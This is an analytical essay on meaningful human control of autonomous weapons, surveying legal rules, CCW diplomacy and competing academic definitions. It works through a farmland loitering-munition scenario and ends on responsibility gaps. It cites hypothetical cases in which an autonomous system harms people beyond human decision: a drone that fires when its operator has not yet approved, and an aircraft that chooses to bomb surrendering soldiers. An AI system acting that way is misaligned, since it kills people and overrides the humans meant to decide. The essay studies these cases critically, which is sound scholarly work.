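# Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapons: What It Requires and Whether It Can Extend to Democratic Governance

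## Autonomous weapons, the rules of war and the origin of the demand for human control

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Navies have long used simple versions to shoot down incoming missiles, and armed forces are now extending this autonomy to mobile weapons and more kinds of target. In response, campaigners, scholars and many states have proposed a standard called meaningful human control, a phrase that dates from 2013. It requires that people have enough information, time, understanding and power over an attack to really decide on it and be held responsible for it. States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014 without agreeing on a treaty, and they still dispute whether the existing law of war already covers these weapons. A wider question is whether control over a weapon is worth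 much when citizens have no say in the decision to use force.

### Which weapons the definition covers

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, uses essentially the same definition in its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, movement, weight or a radar signal. The weapon compares the reading with a "target profile", a general description of the kind of thing it should hit, and strikes if they match. None of this requires artificial intelligence. A weapon is autonomous if it performs two critical functions, selecting a target and applying force to it, without human intervention. Steering itself to a place a human chose does not make a machine an autonomous weapon.

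Because of this mechanism, the person who activates the weapon knows what sort of object it will strike, but not which one, or exactly when and where. This uncertainty comes up throughout the debate. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, call it a core problem with such weapons, because an attacker is legally expected to judge the particular case.

Weapons differ in how much of the target selection humans do. A remotely piloted drone such as the American-built Reaper is not autonomous in this sense, because its crew picks each target and releases each weapon. A small attack drone may lose its radio link to jamming after its pilot has marked a vehicle on the screen. Its software then tracks the vehicle and flies the last stretch alone. Nobody can call the drone back, but it still falls outside the ICRC's definition, which excludes "locking on"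 to a target that someone has already defined. If the same drone loses the vehicle and searches for another that fits a stored profile, it has selected a target and falls inside the definition, though an observer on the ground might see no difference between the two flights.

Ship-defence guns, known as close-in weapon systems, are a clearer case. The best known is the American Phalanx. They detect incoming missiles by radar and can fire without an order, because a crew may have only seconds to react. Active protection systems do a similar job for armoured vehicles. Loitering munitions, which circle over an area before diving on a target, are harder to place because some attack only what an operator chooses, while others can attack anything that matches their target profile. Mines are at the far end of the scale. The ICRC describes them as "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons, since a footstep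 or a passing hull sets them off with nobody watching. The scale therefore does not follow technical progress, since mines are the crudest of these weapons and leave the least room for a human to intervene.

For now, militaries use most of these weapons within narrow limits. According to the ICRC, the usual targets are missiles, radars and warships, most systems operate only where there are no civilians or where barriers keep them out, and a human operator who can intervene supervises almost all of them in real time. Mines are the exception, and their toll on civilians eventually led states to adopt a ban on anti-personnel mines. The ICRC is worried that militaries are now investing in swarms, offensive loitering munitions and wider sets of targets. In late November 2026, the Associated Press reported that activists knew of a few cases of drones striking independently in conflict zones, but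 that nobody had deployed them widely (*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, ABC News, 2026).

Decision-support systems, software that proposes or ranks targets for a person to approve, also fall outside the definition because a human still formally selects the target. The definition cannot establish how much that person decides in practice.

### In, on and out of the loop

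Writers often sort weapons by a person's role in the "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding whether to fire, and firing. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot fire until someone approves the target. With a human on the loop, the weapon fires by itself while someone watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the weapon is active.

These labels are convenient but not very informative. Lena Trabucco, a scholar of international law at the US Naval War College, shows why with a hypothetical case in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. A drone spots enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote place and predicts that the vehicle will reach a residential area in fifteen seconds. It sends its operators a request to strike. With three seconds left, the operator is still deciding whether to approve it. The drone fires with one second left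 and kills six non-combatants.

All three labels fit this weapon in the same attack. The request for approval suggests an operator in the loop, but the software treated silence as permission, as an on-the-loop system does. An operator who cannot reach a judgement in the time allowed is effectively out of the loop. Trabucco concludes that arguing over the operator leaves out people who acted earlier, namely the designers of the system and the planner who allowed it to strike in that area.

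She adds that the wording on the operator's screen also matters. An operator who reads that a target is 95 per cent likely to be hostile might respond differently from one who reads that there is a one-in-twenty chance it is not, although the two figures are equivalent. This is her conjecture, not an experimental result, but it illustrates how control could vary while the label stays the same.

The operator of the ship's gun is only on the loop and may have no time to veto a particular shot. But on an empty stretch of sea, the operator can know what the radar responds to and that no airliner is near, and can decide when to turn the automatic mode on and off. This person arguably has more control than someone who must approve each strike in fifteen seconds based on a computer's prediction.

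### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs how wars are fought. It says nothing specific about autonomous weapons as a class, but it applies to them as it does to any weapon, and it places its duties on the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks. Four of its rules come up constantly:

- Distinction: attackers must tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and attack only the former.
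- Proportionality: nobody may launch an attack that they expect to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- Precaution: attackers must take constant care to spare civilians, which includes verifying targets as far as feasible and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.
- Weapons review: a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether its forces could use it lawfully.

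None of the four mentions human control. The main legal disagreement is whether they imply it, and experts were divided on this at a 2019 workshop in Stockholm that Boulanin and colleagues drew on. Some held that the only limit is technology, so users can supervise weapons less as the weapons become better at meeting the rules. Others held that the rules require a person to make value judgements, such as how much civilian harm is "excessive", and that better sensors cannot change this. Both groups accepted that, in practice, users should control what a weapon may target, where it operates and how a person can supervise it, so the dispute is mostly about whether those controls are temporary or permanent.

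### The treaty forum in Geneva

States have taken that disagreement to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty meant to ban or restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering to combatants or strike civilians indiscriminately. The convention itself contains only general provisions. The prohibitions are in its protocols, of which there are five so far, and any state party may propose another, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Campaigners attach great importance to the precedent set in 1995, when the parties adopted a protocol against blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them in war, which suggests that a ban need not wait for casualties. Discussions of autonomous weapons began in informal meetings in 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts has continued them since 2017.

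The CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. The same rule applies to the expert group, whose mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument "by consensus" and "without prejudging its nature" (UNODA, 2025).

The convention's review conference in November 2026 showed the effect of this rule. Seven states proposed opening negotiations on a treaty. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing law was enough. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, and the conference settled on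 "elaborate" instead. The experts now have until 2028 to write a text whose legal form remains undecided. A large majority therefore has less influence in this forum than in most others, and the adopted wording tends to be whatever the most reluctant military power will accept.

### Article 36 and the phrase of 2013

The demand for meaningful human control started in an argument about British policy. In 2011 the UK Ministry of Defence issued a doctrine note on unmanned aircraft. It described an aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports to a supervisor, who authorises an attack. The note said it would be "only a small technical step" from there to let the aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors, and that this would be "entirely legal" if the controlling system assessed the legal principles properly. But in March 2013 Lord Astor, a defence minister, assured the House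 of Lords that the operation of weapons systems "will always be under human control".

The two statements are compatible only if "human control" means very little. Article 36, a small British organisation that shares its name with the treaty provision requiring states to review new weapons, set out to make this point. It published *Killer Robots* (2013) on 23 April that year, the day the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London, according to Article 36's press release *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013). Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare* credits Richard Moyes, Article 36's director, with coining the phrase "meaningful human control".

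Article 36 started by observing that somebody always sets some parameters for a weapon's mission. If that were enough for human control, every weapon would qualify and the ministerial promise would rule none out. The government relied on this idea in June 2013, when a minister told the House of Commons that a few defensive systems could run in automatic mode but that "there is always a person involved in setting the parameters" (transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics*, 2013).

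Article 36 acknowledged that people defend ship-mounted anti-missile guns as lawful because the operator understands what the sensor reacts to and limits where and for how long the gun is active. It did not claim that automatic fire was always wrong, but it objected that British doctrine gave no guidance on how tight those limits had to be. Without such guidance, a state could gradually widen the area, lengthen the time and loosen the target description, while claiming at each step that humans were in control.

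The paper therefore asked the government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks". It named three minimum requirements, which later definitions have refined: adequate information about the target, the context and the weapon's effects; a positive human action to start the attack; and accountability for the outcome. The words "over individual attacks" matter because, in Article 36's view, a single attack may include several target objects, but control stops being meaningful once a weapon conducts multiple attacks that each need their own timely consideration. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), pointed out that the phrase soon circulated without these words. Without them, a government could say it controls a weapon *system* because engineers tested it thoroughly, even if no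 one considers any particular strike.

### Two premises

Three years later Moyes and the political scientist Heather Roff gave diplomats at the CCW a fuller account. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, derive the requirement from two premises:

1. People broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control whatsoever.
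2. A human who simply presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense.

It follows that some control is necessary and that a token amount is not enough, but the argument does not establish how much is enough, as Roff and Moyes acknowledge. They use "meaningful" mainly to signal that states still have to work out what form of control they require, and they expect the answer to be partly political.

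The premise about machines without any control states a widely shared opinion without giving a reason for it, so a government that does not share the opinion has no argument to answer yet. Taken literally, it also rules out almost nothing, since a person activates even the simplest mine. The button premise, an idea Article 36 (2015) had already put to British members of Parliament, is the one that makes the standard demanding. It covers more than the definition of autonomous weapons does, because the person at the button is *in* the loop. Anyone who accepts it therefore has reason to worry about decision-support systems as well.

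Trabucco doubts that the 2013 proposal adds much. She argues that the law already obliges attackers to gather information about a target, and that accountability after an attack has no effect on how the machine behaves during it. Requiring a person to authorise every engagement would count as control, but it would sacrifice the speed that makes autonomy attractive. The last point is true, though a supporter of the standard can accept that loss. Roff and Moyes have a better reply to the charge that the proposal is redundant. Legal duties apply to an "attack", and nobody has fixed how large or how long an attack can be. If a state treats a week of strikes across a province as one attack, its commander can technically comply with the law while knowing very little about any single target. An explicit requirement of human control over each attack, at the level of the unit doing the fighting, is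 meant to prevent states from defining an attack that broadly.

According to Project Ploughshares, Roff now worries that many people take meaningful human control to mean a degree of physical control that nobody expects, or could have, over weapons in general. On that reading, an older and less accurate weapon can seem preferable merely because a human pushes the button, even though the standard originally required more than that.

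## What the main definitions of meaningful human control require

People who use the term "meaningful human control" all agree that pressing a button without understanding is not control, but they disagree about what else a person must know and be able to do. The leading definitions appeared between 2014 and 2021, mostly in papers for diplomats in Geneva, and the same weapon can satisfy one definition but not another.

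A hypothetical mission shows how the definitions differ. A commander has a report of enemy armoured vehicles somewhere in a five-by-five-kilometre area of farmland. A crew launches a loitering munition with a single warhead. It will circle over the area for up to 30 minutes, compare its sensor readings with a stored profile of an armoured vehicle, and dive on the first match. Nobody has to approve the strike, and in the basic version the crew has no radio link to stop it. The commander does not know that a farmer is driving a tractor in one of the fields and that an ambulance is on a nearby road.

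### Control over an attack or over an operation

In their 2016 paper, Roff and Moyes went on from their two premises to list four elements of control:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent. It behaves as expected within known limits, it breaks down without causing a disaster, and an ordinary user can find out what it is doing and why.
- The user has accurate information about the outcome sought, the way the weapon works and the place where it will operate.
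- A person starts the process while that information is still relevant, and a person, process or other system can intervene in time.
- People answer for the result, including the organisations that produced the weapon as well as whoever launched it.

Roff and Moyes apply these elements before, during and after the fighting. Before a war, designers and trainers can make a weapon predictable and write guidance on where forces may use it. During an attack, a commander weighs what the weapon is likely to do in a particular place. Afterwards, investigators and courts establish who was responsible, and the prospect of being held responsible should make designers and commanders more careful.

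Good design and honest investigations cannot make up for a lack of human control during the attack. Roff and Moyes require control over each attack, so a general's approval of a campaign does not count as control over the strikes in it. Human Rights Watch (2016) similarly understands meaningful human control as control over selecting and engaging targets.

The Dutch government has defended a looser view, the "wider loop", in which commanders exercise meaningful control when they plan the operation. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), the international lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher of science Guglielmo Tamburrini accept that planning may be enough when the target is something like a bridge, which planners can find on a map and expect to stay there. Planning is of little help with targets of opportunity, which nobody has located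 when the planning ends. The farmland mission is somewhere in between, because the commander has good reason to think the vehicles are there but does not know exactly where. On the wider-loop view, careful planning would presumably be enough for meaningful control of that mission.

The answer is less clear under Roff and Moyes's elements. The mission could count as a single attack, since it involves one warhead and one group of vehicles. A companion paper by Moyes, Article 36 (2016), discusses a very similar case and suggests that letting a weapon strike individual vehicles in a group might be reasonable if the group is in a bounded area the commander knows about. As the group spreads out, the commander understands less of the ground it covers, and at some point can no longer make a reasonable legal assessment. Moyes says that existing law does not settle where that point is. The farmland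 mission probably fails, because the commander lacks basic information about civilians in the area and nobody can intervene for half an hour. But both faults are matters of degree, and an armed force could correct them without having a person choose the vehicle.

### Full or adequate information

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a network of academics unrelated to the Red Cross, had already presented a stricter test at the first CCW meeting on the subject. ICRAC (2014) named three minimum conditions. Whoever commands or operates the weapon needs "full contextual and situational awareness" of the place under attack, and has to be in a position to respond if something there has changed since the planning. Someone must think actively about the attack, with enough time to consider what the target is, whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and what else the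 attack might damage. There must also be a way to call off the attack quickly.

The farmland mission meets none of these requirements. The commander does not know about the ambulance, nobody thinks about the particular vehicle before the munition dives on it, and nobody can stop the dive.

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, objected that people have hardly ever fought under such conditions. Soldiers have lacked a perfect view of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and nobody can call back a thrown rock. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, yet in their view the pilot is clearly in control. Horowitz and Scharre, who wrote for an American think tank, the Center for a New American Security, therefore worked in the other direction. They looked at weapons that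 armed forces already use without much controversy, including the automatic defences that at least 30 countries possessed, and tried to identify what the human role in all of them has in common. They arrived at three components:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
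3. Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and instructors have trained the operators, so that the operators can control its use effectively.

Horowitz and Scharre prefer "adequate" information, the term Article 36 used in 2013, to ICRAC's "full" information, so nobody needs the complete picture. A pilot can rely on the people who chose a fixed target in advance, provided each person answers for their own part. They also explicitly accept "fire and forget" weapons, which a crew cannot recall, as long as trained operators understand how the weapon will behave in a given environment and what its limits are.

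Apart from the wider loop, Horowitz and Scharre's account is the only one under which the farmland mission could pass as it stands. Tests would have to show that the weapon reliably distinguishes an armoured vehicle from a tractor, and the commander would need good reason to expect little civilian traffic. A crew that launches knowing neither of these things fails this test too.

They are right that nobody could meet the demand for "full" awareness if it is taken literally, but ICRAC does not seem to have applied it that way. In the same statement, ICRAC says that guns such as Phalanx "may be acceptable" for defence against military objects, even though no one has time to deliberate about an incoming missile.

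But if a definition has to fit the weapons that armed forces already use, as Horowitz and Scharre's method requires, it can hardly be used to criticize any established practice. Roff and Moyes leave open how much weight current practice should have. The rock is also a poor comparison in one respect, because it lands within seconds and near where the thrower aimed, while the loitering munition might pick its target twenty minutes after the last human decision, when the people and vehicles below have moved.

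This disagreement reflects a further one about whether meaningful human control adds to existing law. Horowitz and Scharre describe two schools of thought. One treats meaningful human control as a principle of design and use that helps people comply with the existing law of war, while the other treats it as an additional rule, so that an autonomous weapon could satisfy distinction and proportionality and still be illegal. Horowitz and Scharre decline to take sides, but the second component of their definition uses existing law to determine what information people need. It therefore offers little to anyone who worries, as Article 36 does, that armed forces will stretch the law's terms.

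### Approving a strike or being able to stop it

Suppose now that the crew has a video link. The software could show them a vehicle and wait for their approval. It could also announce that it is about to strike and go ahead unless they object. Noel Sharkey, who chaired ICRAC, argued that neither is good enough. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, adapted a scale from research on how people supervise machines and gave a verdict on each level:

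1. A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack. This is the ideal.
2. A program lists targets and a human chooses among them. This could be acceptable if the person really deliberates.
3. A program selects a target and a human must approve it. This is unacceptable.
4. A program selects a target and a human has a limited time to veto it. This is unacceptable.
5. A program selects a target and attacks without human involvement. This is unacceptable.

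Sharkey rejects level 3 even though the weapon cannot fire until someone agrees, and the reason is psychological. Fast, automatic thinking favours whatever explanation comes first and ignores evidence that is missing. Someone who sees people loading muck rakes onto a truck may take the rakes for rifles. If a computer has already labelled the truck a target, the observer is even less likely to question that impression, and Sharkey cites an experiment with missile operators in support. A veto adds time pressure. It also means that the attack goes ahead if the operator does nothing, even if the operator is hesitating because of doubt about the target. Sharkey considers this contrary to the legal presumptions that protect civilians.

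The boundary between levels 2 and 3 is less convincing. Sharkey admits that a ranked list is a problem because people tend to accept whatever is at the top. An operator with ten minutes and a clear picture to assess one proposed vehicle would seem to have more control than an operator with ten seconds to choose from a list of six, yet the scale ranks the hurried operator as having more control. Sharkey's reasons are about time and attention, but the levels describe who proposes and who decides, which does not always determine how much time and attention the operator can give.

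On this scale, the farmland mission fails in its basic version, with a veto, and with an approval prompt. It could pass if the crew chose the vehicle themselves and had time to examine it properly.

### Control that varies with the weapon and its task

Amoroso and Tamburrini borrow Sharkey's scale, with small changes, but not his fixed verdicts. An earlier version of their model, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, was an ICRAC report. It criticises uniform definitions for being either too permissive over a populated area or too restrictive for a gun that shoots down rockets. What stays the same in their model is what the humans are there for. They have to prevent a malfunctioning weapon from harming civilians, and they have to be in a position where a court could fairly hold them responsible for a crime. And decisions about people's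 lives and property have to come from a moral agent, which a machine is not. (Other philosophers define control by whether a system responds to human reasons.)

Rules of the form "if this, then that" connect those purposes to particular weapons. The "if" part describes what the mission is, where it takes place and how the weapon works. The "then" part states the level of control. The default is that a human chooses the target, as in levels 1 and 2, and anything less needs an exception that states have agreed internationally. In the 2021 paper, Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest a few:

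- A veto (level 4) may be enough for weapons that only defend against objects, such as incoming shells.
- Approval (level 3) may be enough when people chose the target during planning and the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed.
- Approval may also be enough for attacks on people or crewed vehicles in places without civilians, such as the high seas or a desert.

They treat loitering, machine learning and swarming as reasons for more control because these features make a weapon harder to predict. The farmland mission is offensive, takes place where civilians live and work, and depends on loitering to find vehicles that can move. It qualifies for no exception, so the crew would have to choose the target.

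Two existing weapons resemble the munition in the example. Israel's Harpy NG can circle for up to nine hours and attack radar transmitters without further human action. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that an enemy could move a radar from an empty area to a site beside a school during that time. The British Brimstone missile can search for targets inside a "kill box" drawn by an operator. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this a borderline case but conclude that the missile, not the operator, effectively makes the targeting decision. An earlier Brimstone, which worked only in this autonomous mode, did not meet the rules of engagement for the campaign in Afghanistan, and the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that let a person select the target with a laser. This suggests that the Royal Air Force did not consider a kill box enough control in that war, but it does not establish that the kill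 box was illegal, because rules of engagement can be stricter than the law.

The summary of the 2019 report treated full autonomy as incompatible with meaningful human control. The 2021 paper allows that limits on area and time could suffice if they are so tight that the targeting decision is reliably traceable to a human operator. This is an important concession because it means someone could in principle exercise control through the limits alone.

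This model's strict default would be difficult to put into practice because states would have to agree on each exception, and the CCW, which works by consensus, has not even agreed to negotiate a treaty. Unless an agreement already included the obvious exceptions, ships' anti-missile guns would breach it from the first day. Amoroso and Tamburrini hoped that offering exceptions would reduce military opposition, and they also considered negotiations outside the CCW. They argue for a strict default because it would restrict unforeseen weapons from the start, so a government could not exploit a gap in a list of prohibitions.

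### How the limits change the verdict

The table applies each account to three versions of the farmland mission.

| Account | No link after launch | Crew can veto | Crew must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roff and Moyes | Probably fails | Depends on what the commander knows about the area | Passes if the crew understands what it is approving |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Passes with good tests and intelligence | Passes on the same terms | Passes on the same terms |
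| ICRAC | Fails | Fails without full awareness and time to deliberate | Fails without full awareness and time to deliberate |
| Sharkey | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Fails | Fails | Fails here, but could pass in an empty desert |

An armed force could also leave the link as it is and restrict the mission. Such limits arguably count as a form of control because they make the outcome easier to predict. Article 36 argues that, in environments of equal complexity, a larger area and a longer operation necessarily reduce control. People and objects come and go, and the commander's aims may change after launch. Complexity matters because a commander may understand a large area of sea better than a small area of land. The ICRC's 2016 position, quoted by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), combined limits on the task,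 targets, surroundings, area and duration with human oversight and the ability to deactivate the weapon.

Limits on area and duration address different gaps in the commander's knowledge. At 50 kilometres an hour, an ambulance that is 25 kilometres outside the search area at launch can enter it within the half hour. If the munition is active for only five minutes, an ambulance more than about four kilometres away cannot arrive in time. Shrinking the area from 25 square kilometres to one does not change either distance, but it makes it easier to check who is there at launch and less likely that a passing vehicle will cross the area. Shrinking the area but keeping the half hour therefore deals with the tractor better than with the ambulance.

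Suppose the crew checks a single field and then activates the munition over it for five minutes. The mission now passes Horowitz and Scharre's test fairly comfortably. It also has a good chance of passing under the elements set out by Roff and Moyes, although Roff and Moyes would still want some means of intervening. Amoroso and Tamburrini's qualification about very tight limits might apply, but their view of the Brimstone kill box suggests they would be hard to satisfy. The mission still fails for ICRAC and Sharkey, because nobody considers the particular vehicle before the strike.

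Limits on the type of target have more mixed effects. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) proposes that rules could apply to the target profile itself. A "vehicles only" rule would protect people on foot, including soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, but not the farmer or the ambulance crew, who are in vehicles. Protecting them takes a narrower profile, such as one that requires tracks and a turret. Even a profile that covers any armoured vehicle could still match a military ambulance built on the same chassis as a troop carrier.

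The ICRC's 2021 proposal, as Amoroso and Tamburrini summarise it, would ban autonomous attacks on people but permit attacks on objects if a human supervises and can veto them. A munition that attacks only vehicles and has a video link might therefore be allowed, provided that a vehicle with soldiers inside counts as an object. Amoroso and Tamburrini themselves put crewed vehicles in the same category as human targets.

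The main question is whether control means being able to predict what a weapon will hit or deciding to hit a particular thing. Tighter limits on where and how long the weapon operates can provide as much control of the first kind as anyone wants, but they provide the second kind only when the area is so small and the time so short that choosing them amounts to choosing the target.

### Is "meaningful" too vague?

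Crootof reports that several states complained at the CCW in 2015 that the concept was "too vague, subjective and unclear". To illustrate the problem, Crootof imagines three states that could all sincerely support meaningful human control. The first thinks it requires informed approval of every action by the weapon, the second thinks an operator who can watch and veto is enough, and the third thinks the original programming is enough. Listing the elements of control helps only up to a point, because states can still disagree about what counts as "informed" or "sufficient".

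Article 36 considered replacing "meaningful" with "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" or "necessary", but observed that each would be just as vague until states said what kind of control they meant. The American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has the same problem.

The latest proposed alternative to "meaningful" is "mindful". *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons* (Holland Michel, 2026) argues that "meaningful" is too passive as well as too vague. Under the norms that states are discussing, an operator could have a kill switch and a clear chain of command without ever thinking about what the weapon is doing. A mindful operator would be present, conscious and undistracted, and would ask whether tiredness, bias or missing information was affecting the decision. Designers could encourage this by, for instance, making a weapon's interface block approval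 until the operator has checked another source for civilians nearby. Holland Michel accepts that it may be too late to replace the established phrase, and suggests that investigators could use mindfulness as a standard after an incident.

The complaint about passivity is fair, and the idea of an interface that forces a second check is useful. But the demand is not new: ICRAC asked for "active cognitive participation" in 2014, and Roff and Moyes's remark about the "fire" button concerns the same failing. It is not obvious that "mindful" is the more precise word, since investigators would still have to decide how much attention was enough. The term also leaves out things that the other accounts include. The crew in the farmland example could be fully mindful at launch and still not know about the ambulance. Judging the operator's state of mind might even lead investigators to blame someone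 whose superiors allowed ten seconds for the decision.

Crootof answers the charge of vagueness more directly, arguing that the law of war already relies on open standards. It prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature and weapons that cause "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". These standards exclude the extreme cases and leave room for good-faith disagreement about the rest. States often find it easier to agree on a general principle first and work out its content through practice, and a flexible rule can cover weapons not yet invented. Campaigners and humanitarian organisations have kept the phrase "meaningful human control", and the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement from November, has it in its title.

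Crootof does limit how states may interpret meaningful human control. It should add to the rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution and never weaken them. A commander may have to choose between a precision-guided munition and a bomber with a human pilot, and the munition will often put fewer civilians at risk. Crootof would reject any definition that favoured the bomber merely because a human has more control over it. ICRAC's conditions could favour the bomber for that reason if they applied to every attack.

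The comparison with other open standards is a good answer to the claim that a vague phrase cannot be law, but it is less reassuring about borderline cases. In Crootof's example, campaigners said that anti-personnel mines were already illegal because they are indiscriminate, and the United States replied that "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves, were not. The general standard did not settle that argument, and the states that wanted a clear prohibition had to write a separate treaty. The farmland munition is a similar borderline case. States that agreed only on "meaningful human control" would still have to decide whether 25 square kilometres is too large an area and half an hour too long, or leave each commander to judge.

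## Control as responsiveness to human reasons, and who answers for a death

The definitions that diplomats discussed in Geneva list what a commander or operator must know and do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, asked more generally what kind of control makes a person responsible for an action. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, they took an answer from the debate about free will and applied it to weapons. On their account, control depends on whether a weapon's behaviour follows human reasons and whether somebody understands the weapon well enough to answer for it. Where that person is and how long before the strike they acted matter much less.

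### From free will to weapons

The answer came from *Responsibility and Control* (1998) by the American philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. They look at the process in a person that leads to an action, and they hold the person responsible only if the process has two features:

- It responds to reasons. Given a strong reason to act differently, it would recognise the reason and act on it in a wide enough range of situations. An agoraphobic who sees someone in trouble in the street may know that they ought to help and still be unable to go outside.
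- It is the person's own. They see that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly blame them for the effects. Someone who settles an important question by tossing a coin has adopted the coin as a method and cannot blame it afterwards. A brainwashed person has adopted nothing.

Neither feature requires a special human power to escape cause and effect. Handing part of a decision to a machine therefore does not automatically end anyone's responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the weapon as one part of the process through which people act, and they turn the two features into two necessary conditions for meaningful human control:

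- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system is in a position to understand what it can do, and also to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

The idea of tracking comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which says that a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. A sensor system tracks the presence of children at a target if it would report them whenever they were there and would not report them if they were not. In practice, someone has to decide how reliable the system must be.

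Requiring a weapon to respond to human reasons is a stricter test than requiring a good record. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies perfectly but had learned to detect snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A munition that hit only tanks in trials might likewise be responding to a feature that tractors share.

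Tracking applies to reasons as well as facts. If the people at the target turned out to be children, and this changed the commander's reasons for attacking, the system's behaviour would have to change too.

### Why a person at the trigger is neither necessary nor enough

Scholars had already disagreed about whether someone must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, argued that someone must. Mark Roorda argued that commanders keep control if they follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, before launch. In his view, either the weapon operates in conditions where it does what the commander intends, or the commander has knowingly used it outside those conditions and is to blame.

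Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda on the principle that control, in the morally relevant sense, is possible despite distance, delay and a good deal of machinery. It can also come from the surroundings. A driverless car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control if planners give it a separate lane. By the same logic, a commander whose munition cannot recognise an ambulance could use it only where no ambulance will come.

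They doubt, however, that existing procedures are enough. Before launching an autonomous weapon, a general would have to consider its range and accuracy, its ability to comply with the law where it will be used, how much supervision the mission needs, whether anyone could deactivate the weapon immediately, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained. A general can be officially required to assess all this without being able to do so. In 2018 they concluded that a robot free to start attacks unsupervised on a typical modern battlefield would not be under meaningful human control.

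The account requires the same responsiveness to reasons when a person pulls the trigger. An operator who presses a button by reflex when a light goes on helps cause the strike, but the strike would have gone ahead whether or not there was a good reason for it. The same is true of an operator who approves whatever the snow-detecting classifier proposes.

Control can also fail when the people who understand a weapon are not the ones who accept responsibility for it. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commander's responsibility. The commander accepts that responsibility but, for lack of training, overestimates what the weapon can do. Even if everyone means well, tracing fails because nobody both understands the weapon and sees themselves as answerable for it.

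Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's standard for meaningful human control is about whether people are responsible for an attack, so an attack can meet it and still be a crime. For example, a commander may know that a weapon cannot comply with the law of war and still use it in an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage. They say that this weapon is under meaningful human control, because it does what the commander wants and the commander is plainly guilty.

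### The responsibility gap, premise by premise

Tracing is meant to prevent a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible because none controlled or could foresee it. Andreas Matthias introduced the problem in 2004. His argument, as *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* and *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* present it, runs roughly as follows:

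1. It is fair to blame someone for what a machine does only if they could predict and control it to some degree.
2. A machine that learns from experience may do things that its makers and users could not predict or control.
3. So such machines will sometimes cause harm for which it is fair to blame nobody.

Society must then either accept these harms or do without the machines. Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that in war the first option is closed. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* quotes the case, which stipulates that there was no targeting error. The aircraft acted on reasons it had formed itself. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, sets out the reasoning:

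1. A just war requires that someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it.
2. The candidates are the designers, the commanding officer and the machine.
3. None is suitable. The designers could not foresee what the machine would learn, the officer did not choose the target, and punishing a machine makes little sense.
4. So armed forces should not use such weapons.

Sparrow's example depends on a machine that makes its own choices. *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, by the philosopher Sven Nyholm, points out how often writers on the subject assume this. Nyholm prefers to see people as supervisors who act together with the machine, so they can still be held responsible when something goes wrong. The assumption does not fit a loitering munition that compares sensor readings with a stored profile, because its commander chose the profile, the area and the time.

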